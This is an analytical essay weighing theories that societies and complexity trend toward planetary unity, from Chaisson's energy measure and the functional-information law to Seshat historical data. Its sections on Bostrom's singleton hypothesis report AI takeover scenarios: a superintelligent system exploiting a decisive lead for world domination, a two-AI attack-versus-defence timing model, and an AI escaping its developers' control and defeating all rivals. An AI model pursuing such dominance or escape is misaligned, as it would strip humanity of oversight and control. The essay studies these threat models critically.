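Leaving out the buildings creates another problem, because the power and the mass should belong to the same system. If the system consists only of human bodies, the power should be the energy in their food, and the result is about 20,000, the same as for one person. Chaisson could include working machines, but he would then have to decide whether a heated house or a busy road is a working part of society.

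### Bacteria, flames and computer chips

Some simple organisms have very high values. Solis reports that in Chaisson's book, the soil bacterium *Azotobacter* reaches 10 million and the gut bacterium *E. coli* 1 million, while a person riding a bicycle reaches about 100,000. Chaisson suggests that *Azotobacter* is active in bursts and otherwise lies dormant as a spore. He adds that small organisms have a large surface area for their volume and that a single cell must perform every function of life. Solis replies that *E. coli* does not form spores and that plants also have dormant periods as seeds.

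A flame is an even clearer exception. If a candle flame releases 70 watts and contains a third of a milligram of hot gas, its energy rate density is about 2 trillion erg per second per gram. That is millions of times higher than a brain's, although a flame has far less structure.

Computer chips also outrank brains on Chaisson's measure. He gave the Pentium II, a chip from the late 1990s, a value of 100 billion, compared with 150,000 for the brain. He accepted that the chip was more complex because it calculated faster, though not that it was more sentient. Solis considers this circular. Most specialists would call the brain more complex, and Chaisson's measure cannot show they are wrong unless there is an independent reason to trust it.

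The chip's high value partly reflects waste, because Chaisson counts all the energy that flows through a system, including what it loses as heat. If two computers have the same mass and do the same work but one uses ten times the power, that one will rate as ten times as complex, and making it more efficient would lower its rating.

Chaisson's general reply to exceptions is that variation is a normal part of evolution and that the overall trend matters more than precise values. A narrower defence would compare only similar things, such as mammals with reptiles or a modern aircraft with an early car. This would rule out comparing flames with brains, but it would also give up the single scale from galaxies to societies, which Chaisson considers one of the measure's main attractions. Solis still expects the measure to agree with most of the major steps in Big History's account.

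Even within biology, the trend is doubtful. Chaisson gave simple, plant-like organisms such as algae a low value, which supported his claim that energy use rose as life evolved. Makarieva and colleagues trace this value to a calculation for the whole biosphere, which included the wood of trees. They recalculated it for phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the sea, and got about 100,000, the same as their figure for the human brain. They find no consistent rise across the history of life, and conclude that most organisms fall between about 10,000 and 100,000.

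They do accept part of Chaisson's case. Mammals use more energy than reptiles of the same size, and this may help them compete. A typical mainland lizard population uses about 0.00002 watts per square metre of land. On islands, where lizards face less competition from mammals, the figure is about 15 times higher. But a competitive advantage for some animals is much weaker evidence than a trend throughout nature would be.

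### More energy does not mean fewer powers

Even if Chaisson is right that energy rate density keeps rising, it does not follow that independent groups are merging, because energy rate density is just power divided by mass. If two countries each use 1 trillion watts and each have 20 million tonnes of people, both have a value of 500,000 erg per second per gram. If they unite, power and mass both double, so the value stays the same. Splitting one of them into fifty republics would not change the combined value either.

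*Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (Chaisson, 2022) uses the measure to track the complexity of individual nation-states and their cities. Each state can become more energy-rich while remaining independent.

Unification could even lower Chaisson's measure of complexity. Rival countries maintain separate armies and may build factories that duplicate one another. A world government that eliminated some of this duplication would save energy.

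A larger whole does not always use energy more intensely than its parts. The Milky Way has a lower energy flow per gram than the Sun, although it contains the Sun and about 100 billion other stars. Among closely related animals, the larger ones usually use less energy per gram. Makarieva and colleagues regard modern civilization's high energy use as a warning of possible collapse, not as a sign of order.

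Chaisson's evidence shows a trend that could stop or reverse, not a law that requires energy rate density to keep rising. He notes that many systems increase their energy rate density quickly for a limited time and then level off, and he denies that the data reveal any purpose or plan.

### A law of increasing functional information

In 2023 a group that included the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen did propose a law. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, measure information instead of energy. They ask how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a particular job. If *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well as the one in question, its functional information, in bits, is

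*I* = −log₂ *F*

The biologist Jack Szostak had introduced this idea in 2003, and short strands of RNA can illustrate it. Each position in a strand holds one of four chemical units, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strands of length ten. If 1,024 of them can bind to a certain molecule with at least a given strength, the fraction is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. It would be 20 bits if only one strand could do so, and zero if all of them could.

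Szostak also tested the idea in the laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) describes how he made many RNA strands, selected those that bound to a target molecule, introduced small changes and repeated the process. The functional information of the best strands approached the theoretical maximum.

Wong and colleagues' law states that functional information will increase if many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for some function. They apply it to non-living things as well, where the function may simply be to last. They describe three kinds of selection:

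- **Static persistence** favours stable objects, such as a mineral that resists decay.
- **Dynamic persistence** favours processes that keep themselves going, as a star or an organism does.
- **Novelty generation** favours systems that can keep inventing new functions.

Their main non-living example is minerals. About 20 kinds formed around ageing stars. Planets then exposed these materials to new temperatures, pressures and chemicals, and Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds.

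A system's functional information depends on which function is considered. In the 2026 Nautilus interview *Time Brings Order to the Universe*, Wong said that a coffee cup has much more functional information for holding coffee than for being a paperweight, because more arrangements of its atoms would make a good paperweight than would hold coffee well. Wong and colleagues also accept that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex systems, since this requires knowing how well every possible arrangement would perform the function.

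The astrobiologist Sara Walker therefore told Quanta Magazine that she saw no objective way to test the law. Hazen replied that approximate knowledge can be enough, because spacecraft can cross the asteroid belt even though nobody can calculate the asteroids' motions exactly. But astronomers can check their approximations against the asteroids' actual positions, and Hazen would need a comparable check for his.

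Biologists have objected to the law's view of evolution. Root-Bernstein (2024) rejected it in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that complexity can increase while simple things remain common.

The geneticist Michael Lynch went further in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), accusing the law's supporters of ignoring decades of work in his field. Jerry Coyne's post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), quotes Lynch's alternative explanation, that complexity often grows because selection is weak. In a small population, chance can preserve changes that bring no benefit. For example, a gene may be copied by accident, and each copy may then lose a different part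 of the original job, so the organism needs two genes to do what one did before. Coyne adds that natural selection can also favour simplicity, as in tapeworms, which have lost their digestive system and many of their senses.

Wong and colleagues could answer that a tapeworm has gained functional information for living inside a host, because few arrangements of parts can do that. This would reconcile the tapeworm with the law, but only if functional information is different from complexity in the ordinary sense. Functional information could then increase as an animal loses organs, so it would be a poor guide to whether societies will grow larger.

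The proposal has nevertheless attracted support. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, speaking to Quanta Magazine, credited it with making such questions "legitimate", and a 2026 biology review, *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, adopts the law. Hazen and Wong expanded the proposal into a book, *Time's Second Arrow*, published in February 2026. Kirkus Reviews praised the book, while Publishers Weekly found it "appealing but underwhelming". In the Nautilus interview, Hazen described the law as a mechanism that works "without any purpose".

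Functional information, like energy rate density, does not measure how many independent agents a system contains. If the function is to keep the peace, either a world government or two hundred states bound by treaties might perform it. The law also requires many different arrangements for selection to act on, and a single world state, like Stewart's planetary organization, might supply fewer of them.

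## Bostrom: from the history of government to an AI singleton

Bostrom forecasts how many independent powers a planet will have, which the measures proposed by Chaisson and by Wong and colleagues do not count. In *What is a Singleton?*, he gives four reasons to think that intelligent life from Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton, with one highest decision-maker. He calls this the singleton hypothesis and sets no date for it.

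### Four reasons to expect a singleton

Bostrom begins with the historical trend from bands to states, citing only Wright's *Nonzero* for it. He counts multinational organizations and regional alliances as the latest steps, and extends the trend to a singleton.

The latest steps in the series took less power from their members than the earlier ones did. A village that became part of a chiefdom lost its independence, but a country that joins the United Nations keeps control of its army and taxes. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to control taxes and territory, so the growth of international organizations may not be progress towards one.

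He also expects new technology to help. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could let a world government find and stop its opponents. Cryptography could have the opposite effect by hiding messages and business from a central authority. These technologies affect how easily a singleton could hold power, but they don't explain who would create one.

A technological breakthrough might allow one agency to create a singleton. If an agency gained a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technique of building things molecule by molecule, it could use that lead to stop others from catching up, without needing anyone's agreement.

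Finally, people may come to want a singleton because it could solve problems that independent powers can't. Countries in an arms race would all be safer if they stopped, but none wants to stop alone. Bostrom adds a race to colonize space, which the economist Robin Hanson predicted would use up the resources everyone was competing for. A catastrophe could strengthen the demand, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But countries gave up little power to either, even after tens of millions of deaths. Bostrom accepts that if a singleton's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely.

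### A brake on evolution

Teilhard, Wright and Stewart all see unity as partly a product of evolution. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom suggested that people may need a singleton to protect them from evolution. *Utopia in the Fog*, an essay on the long-term future, quotes his warning that undirected evolution could lead to "the gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about".

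Suppose minds can run on computers and copy themselves. One kind spends part of its income on music and doubles its numbers every year, while another spends all of its income on copying and triples its numbers. If they start out equal, after ten years the copiers outnumber the music lovers by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, without attacking them.

A singleton could change which minds succeed, for example by taxing copies. Bostrom wanted a policy that covers everyone because a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't.

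One reader objected that evolution only favours agents that are patient and want resources, so music lovers could copy themselves as fast as their rivals now and enjoy the music later. The essay's author replied that evolution favours replication and is extremely unlikely to preserve any particular thing people value. Whoever is right, Bostrom's argument is a reason to want a singleton, but it makes one more likely only if enough people accept it and can act on it.

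### Pulling ahead of everyone else

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority for "complete world domination". The answer depends on how far ahead the leading project is and how fast AI is improving. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes Bostrom's chapter on this question in twelve points in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, and none of them is about the growth of societies from bands to states.

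If capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead of a rival on the same path is always about 19 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, a factor of about 8,000. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of ordinary length could therefore become decisive if progress became fast enough.

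The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, Walker argues that "quintessentially human considerations" stopped the Americans from using their advantage to create a singleton. A member of Grace's reading group doubted that the advantage was decisive, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans, and losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

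Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. Soldiers may refuse orders, and a government may be unwilling to take a risk that could destroy its country. Copies of one machine might all share its goals and accept that risk.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this contest into a simple model. One AI system prepares an attack while another, which began later, prepares a defence. The first system wins if

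*A* < *L* + *D*

*A* is the time needed to prepare the attack, *L* is how far the second system lags behind, and *D* is the time needed to prepare the defence. If the attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 20, the attack comes five days before the defence is ready. If the defence takes only 10 days, it is ready five days before the attack, and both systems survive. The model does not draw on the history of human government. In its simplest form, it has only two systems and assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can.

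Bostrom also thinks a singleton could form more slowly, according to a 2020 summary of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Several superintelligent systems might share the world at first. One could then pull ahead after a second technological transition, or the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

### Removing the historical trend

The historical trend from bands to states is the main reason Bostrom's 2005 forecast gives for expecting societies to unite gradually, without a technological breakthrough or a catastrophe. His other arguments would be unaffected if historians found that there had never been such a trend. Surveillance could still help a world government, a leading AI project could still use its advantage, and a nuclear war might still persuade the survivors to unite. His 2014 argument about a decisive lead does not depend on the trend either.

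Even so, removing the trend could change the conclusion. Suppose a singleton could arise by three independent routes, each with a one in four chance: gradual merger, a decisive lead, and a treaty after a catastrophe. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. Without gradual merger, it falls to 1 − 0.75², or 44 per cent. Bostrom gives no such figures, so readers cannot tell whether "more likely than not" depends on the trend.

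The trend and the AI argument also describe different events. In the trend, societies merge over thousands of years. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, a paper on the history of political integration, finds a long-term movement towards a global state but warns that it "may take a very long time" and describes the forces that might produce such a state as relatively weak at present. In the AI argument, one project overtakes everyone else within months or years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would require decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them. The slow merger of villages into kingdoms is therefore almost no evidence about whether one company will be three months or three years ahead of its rivals.

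In an email quoted in Big Think's *The “singleton hypothesis” predicts the future of humanity*, Bostrom wrote that "year-to-year (or even decade-to-decade) political jitters" are little evidence about civilization's long-term fate. By the same reasoning, a few decades of globalization are little evidence for a singleton.

Some later writers nevertheless extend the trend further back. The *Singleton* entry in the encyclopaedia of LessWrong, a forum known for discussing AI, credits Bostrom with a trend in "the history of life and humanity", although his note starts with hunter-gatherers. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the longer history, using earlier major transitions to argue that the vision of a single, titanic AI mind is "almost certainly wrong". If the same history can support both forecasts,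 it is weak evidence for either.

### Hanson's case for gradual progress

Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years, doubts that one project could suddenly get far ahead of the others. Grace quotes him as saying he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. By architecture he meant a system's overall design, which he thought usually matters much less than getting many details right. A team that improves one detail gains a little, and other teams soon find or copy the improvement. To get thousands of times ahead, a team would have to find a great many improvements first and keep them to itself.

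In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined a fast-growing, competitive economy of brain emulations, computer copies of human minds. *Utopia in the Fog* notes that he considered it extremely unlikely that all the book's claims would come true. Most developers have pursued other kinds of AI, but Hanson's argument about gradual progress doesn't depend on emulations.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related objection in Grace's reading group. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, a modest fraction of the world economy. Inventors also usually gain more by selling a technology than by hiding it. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who probably should not have kept it secret to try to seize power.

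Another reader answered that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the reverse. He accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could still be decisive.

Later evidence supports Hanson's view of how AI improves. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), finds that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, largely through many small changes.

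But small changes can come quickly if AI systems do the research. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but Genewein and colleagues think a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks. A lead could therefore grow very large without any single great discovery, if rivals couldn't copy the improvements.

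### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country might become dominant without a war. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

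*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output, another has 40 per cent, and they don't trade. The larger economy's share rises to 67 per cent by the time it has doubled, 86 per cent when it has grown tenfold and 98 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold.

This is the same kind of runaway growth that described world population until 1962 but not afterward. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because natural limits usually slow it well before it becomes infinite.

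Trade raises the share of world output that a country needs to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would need more than half before it could outgrow them. Forethought finds it plausible that a country could reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would still be expensive, because a country that made advanced computer chips entirely by itself would suffer a large temporary loss of productivity.

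Keeping technology secret may be harder still. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by using and improving on training methods from American companies. American companies also want foreign customers. If a German factory uses American AI to help it build robots, the robots will be in Germany and can build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

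Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a bloc of allies might make it against authoritarian countries. Such a bloc would not yet be a singleton, because its members could still disagree or leave. Wright's mechanism also works against Bostrom's, because the gains from trade that encourage countries to cooperate also spread technology, which makes it harder for one country to dominate.

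A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems replaced the people who knew the secrets. The reader thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

A company would need even faster growth. Forethought puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. At Forethought's initial estimate of one doubling a year, the same growth would take nine years, giving rivals time to catch up and governments time to intervene. Forethought later judged a rapid takeover more plausible, because the company might begin with AI well beyond human level.

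In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the leader could dominate its rivals. An AI system at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could stay close by stealing a model or training their own on its answers, and AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a well-resourced state. A country that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. Faster progress would widen the lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems. That risk makes a world run by the winning country less likely, but an AI system that escaped control and then defeated everyone would still be a singleton.

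Countries might act on a fear of defeat even if no decisive advantage is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a small American lead might compound into a much larger one, and why foreign governments might fear for their countries' survival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which cites Bostrom's definition of a singleton, says that a country with a decisive advantage could use threats or force to stop all other AI programmes. This prospect could provoke the early attack that Wright fears.

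In late 2026, no developer appears to be that far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. The best freely downloadable models come from China and are some months behind. Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become a commodity that many suppliers can provide. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years.

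They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where the best model may be much more useful than a cheap one. A lead of a few months is also within the range Bostrom considered. Several capable developers may therefore keep one another in check while progress is slow enough for them to catch up, but the same lead could become decisive if AI research sped up sharply and the leader kept its improvements secret.

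## Is the growth in scale driven or passive?

The largest organisms alive today are far bigger than anything that lived three billion years ago, and the largest states have far more people than the first states did. Maximum sizes can rise like this even if nothing favours growth, because things that start small have more room to grow than to shrink. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other.

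The difference between a driven and a passive trend matters for planetary unification because a passive trend leaves many small units behind. The planet can't become one whole unless those units disappear.

### A record that rises by chance

Stephen Jay Gould, whose argument about bacteria Stewart tried to answer, gave the passive explanation in his 1996 book *Full House* and in an earlier *Scientific American* article. Life began beside what Gould called the "left wall", the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Lineages that became more complex reached levels of complexity that nothing else occupied, while those that became simpler returned to levels where bacteria already lived.

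Suppose 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of 0, the lowest possible. At every step, each lineage moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 can only move up. The average after *n* steps is about √(2*n*/π). After 100 steps, the average is therefore about 8, and the most complex lineage is at about 33, while about 380 lineages are at 4 or below. Anyone who looked only at the most complex lineage would see impressive progress, even though steps up and down were equally likely above 0.

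If the coin came up heads 60 per cent of the time, the average after 100 steps would be about 22, and very few lineages would remain near the bottom. The average would also keep growing at a steady pace, reaching about 82 after 400 steps, compared with 16 for the fair coin.

Gould thought life looked like the result of the fair coin. Bacteria have always been the most common form of life, and he wrote that "the bacterial mode has never changed in position", meaning the peak of the distribution has stayed where it began. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (Gould, 2001), he added that much of evolution leads to simpler bodies.

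A passive trend can still have causes. Predation may favour larger bodies in one lineage, while a parasite in another saves energy by losing organs it no longer needs. The trend is passive if such causes balance out across lineages. Gould's argument therefore does not refute the mechanisms that Wilson and Stewart propose, but to answer it they must show that gains in scale outnumber losses.

### How to tell the two apart

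The biologist Daniel McShea simulated groups of branching lineages with and without a bias to see how their histories would differ. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) describes two tests. The first looks at the simplest members of a group as it grows more diverse. If they become more complex too, the trend is probably driven. If they stay the same, the trend could be driven or passive, because a weak bias may leave some lineages near the minimum complexity.

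McShea's second test compares ancestors with their descendants. In a driven trend, more descendants should be above their ancestor's level than below it. The test requires an ancestor well above the lower limit, since a bacterium's descendants can hardly become simpler whether the trend is driven or passive.

Biologists also examine subgroups whose members are all far from the limit. The whole group is lopsided, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. If a distant subgroup is symmetrical, the limit probably caused the lopsidedness, but if the subgroup is lopsided too, a bias is more likely. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, used this idea to divide a trend into driven and passive portions, with the size of fossil rodents as an example.

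None of the tests is foolproof. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, points out that the minimum can also rise because the simpler groups happen to die out. A trend can also be driven within each subgroup but passive overall, if some subgroups trend upward and others downward.

### What the fossils and family trees show

McShea measured complexity by the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in a system, whether or not they do anything useful. By this standard, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. This measure avoids the common mistake of ranking animals by how closely they resemble humans and then concluding that evolution leads to humans.

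The results varied from one body part to another. In aquatic arthropods, such as crabs and shrimps, the average number of leg types rose during roughly the first half of the 540 million years covered by a good animal fossil record, then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend. The trend in backbones seems to have been passive. A fish's vertebrae are much alike, whereas a horse's differ greatly along its back, but the minimum variety stayed near the level of fish, and descendants were no more likely to gain variety than to lose it.

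McShea concluded that the evidence justified only "an emphatic agnosticism". Researchers had studied few groups and had often chosen ones in which a trend was already visible.

Levels of nesting are closer to what theorists of planetary unity have in mind. The maximum number of levels has certainly risen, as complex cells appeared, then bodies, then tightly integrated colonies. But three steps are too few for a statistical test, so *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life* (Marcot and McShea, 2015) examines smaller changes in how integrated a group is. For example, the green alga *Gonium* is a cluster of identical cells, while its relative *Volvox* has two kinds of cell and is more of an individual.

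Marcot and McShea used published evolutionary trees to test whether gains in integration were more frequent than losses. In most of their analyses they found no significant difference, and in several groups losses were more frequent. They could have missed a weak bias, and the rare large steps may have had different causes from the small ones. Still, they found no sign of a strong general tendency towards larger wholes.

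The timing of the large steps also weighs against expecting a planetary organism soon. In *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, McShea and Changizi (2003) found that new levels appeared faster and faster until about the time animals diversified. After that, the trend may have slowed or stopped.

### The case for a driven trend in life

Body size provides some evidence on the other side. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life*, found that most of the increase in the size of organisms came from two jumps to a higher level of complexity, with much less from changes within each level. Joining cells together made much larger sizes possible, which supports the theorists' belief that integration is the way to large scale. But the maximum size rose more than the minimum, and Heim and colleagues interpret the pattern as expansion away from a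 lower limit, much as Gould would.

Animals, land plants, fungi and several groups of algae also became multicellular separately, so the step was not a single lucky accident. But repetition alone does not show a bias toward multicellularity. If 10,000 single-celled lineages each had a 1 in 500 chance of becoming multicellular, about 20 would do so and the rest would stay single-celled. To show a bias, biologists would also have to count the lineages that went back to living as single cells.

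### Ten thousand years of human societies

The evidence for a driven trend is stronger in human history. Much of it comes from Seshat, a databank that Peter Turchin built with a large team of historians and archaeologists. Turchin studies history with mathematical models, and his father, Valentin Turchin, introduced the concept of the metasystem transition.

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues studied 414 polities, from independent villages to empires. They chose three places in each of ten world regions: one where centralized societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. For each place, they recorded which polity held it at the turn of every century, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900. They collected data on 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics, including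 population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for the most variation. A single combination accounted for 77 per cent. Polities with more people usually had more officials, better records and more sophisticated money. To test whether this pattern held across continents, Turchin and colleagues predicted each region's values from the other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.53 for Europe, but 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had only eight polities to predict.

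The measures of social complexity in the Seshat data vary along a single dimension, but this does not show that societies become more complex over time, just as the correlation between height and weight does not show that people are getting bigger. Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021), in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, therefore applied the distinction between driven and passive trends to the data. They found that the most common size of polity had increased and the smallest polities had become rarer, whereas in Gould's example of a passive trend, bacteria remained the most common form of life. Increases in complexity also seemed more frequent than decreases. Both results point to a driven trend.

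One reason for the difference is that land is limited. Large animals did not have to eliminate bacteria to evolve, but a kingdom usually expands by taking over its neighbours. A few aggressive empires could remove hundreds of villages from the record even if most polities had no tendency to grow. This may not matter for a forecast of unification, since conquest, like agreement, can unite people.

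But the data probably understate decline. Turchin and colleagues report falls in complexity in most of the places they studied, some of them dramatic, and say that others are hidden because a large neighbour took over as soon as a state collapsed. They also left out polities that arose and disappeared between century marks. The early increases are weak evidence of driven growth, because societies that began as villages were already close to the smallest possible size.

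### War, farming and trade

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes across 373 societies to see which best predicted a society's scale, hierarchy and government a century later. The best predictors were productive and long-established farming and the spread of military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

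Markets, money and public works such as roads did not consistently predict growth, though Turchin and colleagues think they help maintain it. This fits Wilson's and Stewart's emphasis on competition between groups better than Wright's emphasis on gains from trade. But the sample did not include the peoples of the Northwest Coast, Wright's main example of a complex trading society without farming. Turchin and colleagues list that coast among the regions they would like to add.

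Hawaii illustrates how weapons can enlarge a state. When Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands. Western arms soon became available, and one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the archipelago.

Large states might have caused the advances in weaponry, instead of the reverse. Turchin and colleagues reply that stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, which then spread to the empires. Large states therefore probably did not create cavalry, although rich states may have adopted it sooner than poor ones. It is also hard to tell whether iron or cavalry mattered more, because they spread through much the same places. *Rise of the war machines*, a related Seshat study, combined them into one variable for this reason.

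The equations account for about 90 per cent of the variation in complexity. That figure is high partly because a large state is usually still large a century later. Without the terms that represent this persistence, it falls to between 58 and 71 per cent.

Another difficulty is that about 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the 2018 data were missing, mostly because nobody knows the answer. Turchin and colleagues repeated their analysis many times, filling the gaps with a different set of plausible values each time. Leaving out every incomplete record would have been worse, because only one record from Australia and Oceania would have remained.

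Other researchers have questioned whether growth is a single smooth process. Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, found that societies first grew in size, then improved their writing, records and money, and only then grew much larger. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted the polities into clusters by a different method and largely confirmed the earlier results. But both teams used Seshat, so errors in the databank could affect all of these studies. A 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity relied on Seshat.

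### Beyond the largest state yet seen

A driven trend can still stop. The equation that Turchin and colleagues fitted for the scale of a society is, apart from random variation,

*S*(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*W*

*S* is scale. Each unit is a tenfold increase, and 6 corresponds to about a million people. *A* is farm yield in tonnes per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming became common, and *W* runs from 0, for a region with neither iron weapons nor cavalry, to 2, for one with both. The negative *S*² term slows growth more as a society gets larger.

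In a region that produces 1 tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years, *S* settles at about 4.6, or some 36,000 people, without iron or cavalry. If both arrive and nothing else changes, *S* rises and levels off at 6, or a million people. About two-thirds of the rise in *S* happens in the first four centuries. A further large increase requires a new cause.

Empires followed a similar pattern. The largest grew quickly after cavalry spread in the first millennium BCE, but then stayed at around 3 million square kilometres, about 2 per cent of the Earth's land, for nearly two thousand years. Extrapolating from the earlier growth would have given the wrong size for most of that time. The next large increase came with gunpowder.

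Of 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23 per cent had not produced a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE. The growth of states over those two thousand years was therefore a strong tendency, but not a certainty.

The Seshat record ends by 1900, before nuclear weapons and computers, and contains no state that covered the planet, so it can't show whether newer technology will raise the limit that far.

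## Do gains in scale lock in?

If large societies broke up as readily as they formed, a trend towards larger ones would not keep the planet united for long. Theorists of planetary unity therefore need a ratchet, a mechanism that lets societies grow but makes it harder for them to break up.

The most general argument that gains in scale lock in comes from Donald Campbell, a social scientist who worked with Heylighen on cooperation. Campbell summed up evolution as blind variation and selective retention, meaning that things change without foresight and stable or useful arrangements survive. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) gives the example of gravel on a road. Tyres knock the stones about with no bias towards the edges, but the gravel collects there because stones at the edge stay put while those in the middle soon move again. Atoms likewise collide at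 random, and some form molecules that hold together because pulling them apart takes more energy than is usually available. Those molecules can then become parts of something larger.

In *The Principle of Selective Retention*, Heylighen (1991) extends the formula to every kind of system: "Stable configurations are retained, unstable ones are eliminated". He admits that this is a tautology, because "stable" just means hard to eliminate. The principle therefore can't be used to predict whether a world government would be stable.

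Molecules are also a poor model for governments. Bickhard and Campbell distinguish things that hold together by themselves, such as rocks, from things that need a constant supply of energy or materials. For example, water heated from below can form a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents, which disappears when the heat is turned off. A state is more like the heated water, because it collapses if people stop growing food, paying taxes and obeying its officials.

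### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) how stable parts speed up the growth of complex things. He described two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so a call can undo the work of adding hundreds of parts. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and then joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes Hora 111 small assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), and a call undoes only the one in progress.

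Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call as each part goes in. Tempus finishes a watch on about one attempt in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora completes a ten-part assembly on about nine attempts in ten. The average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of *k* parts is

*S* = (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1) / 0.01

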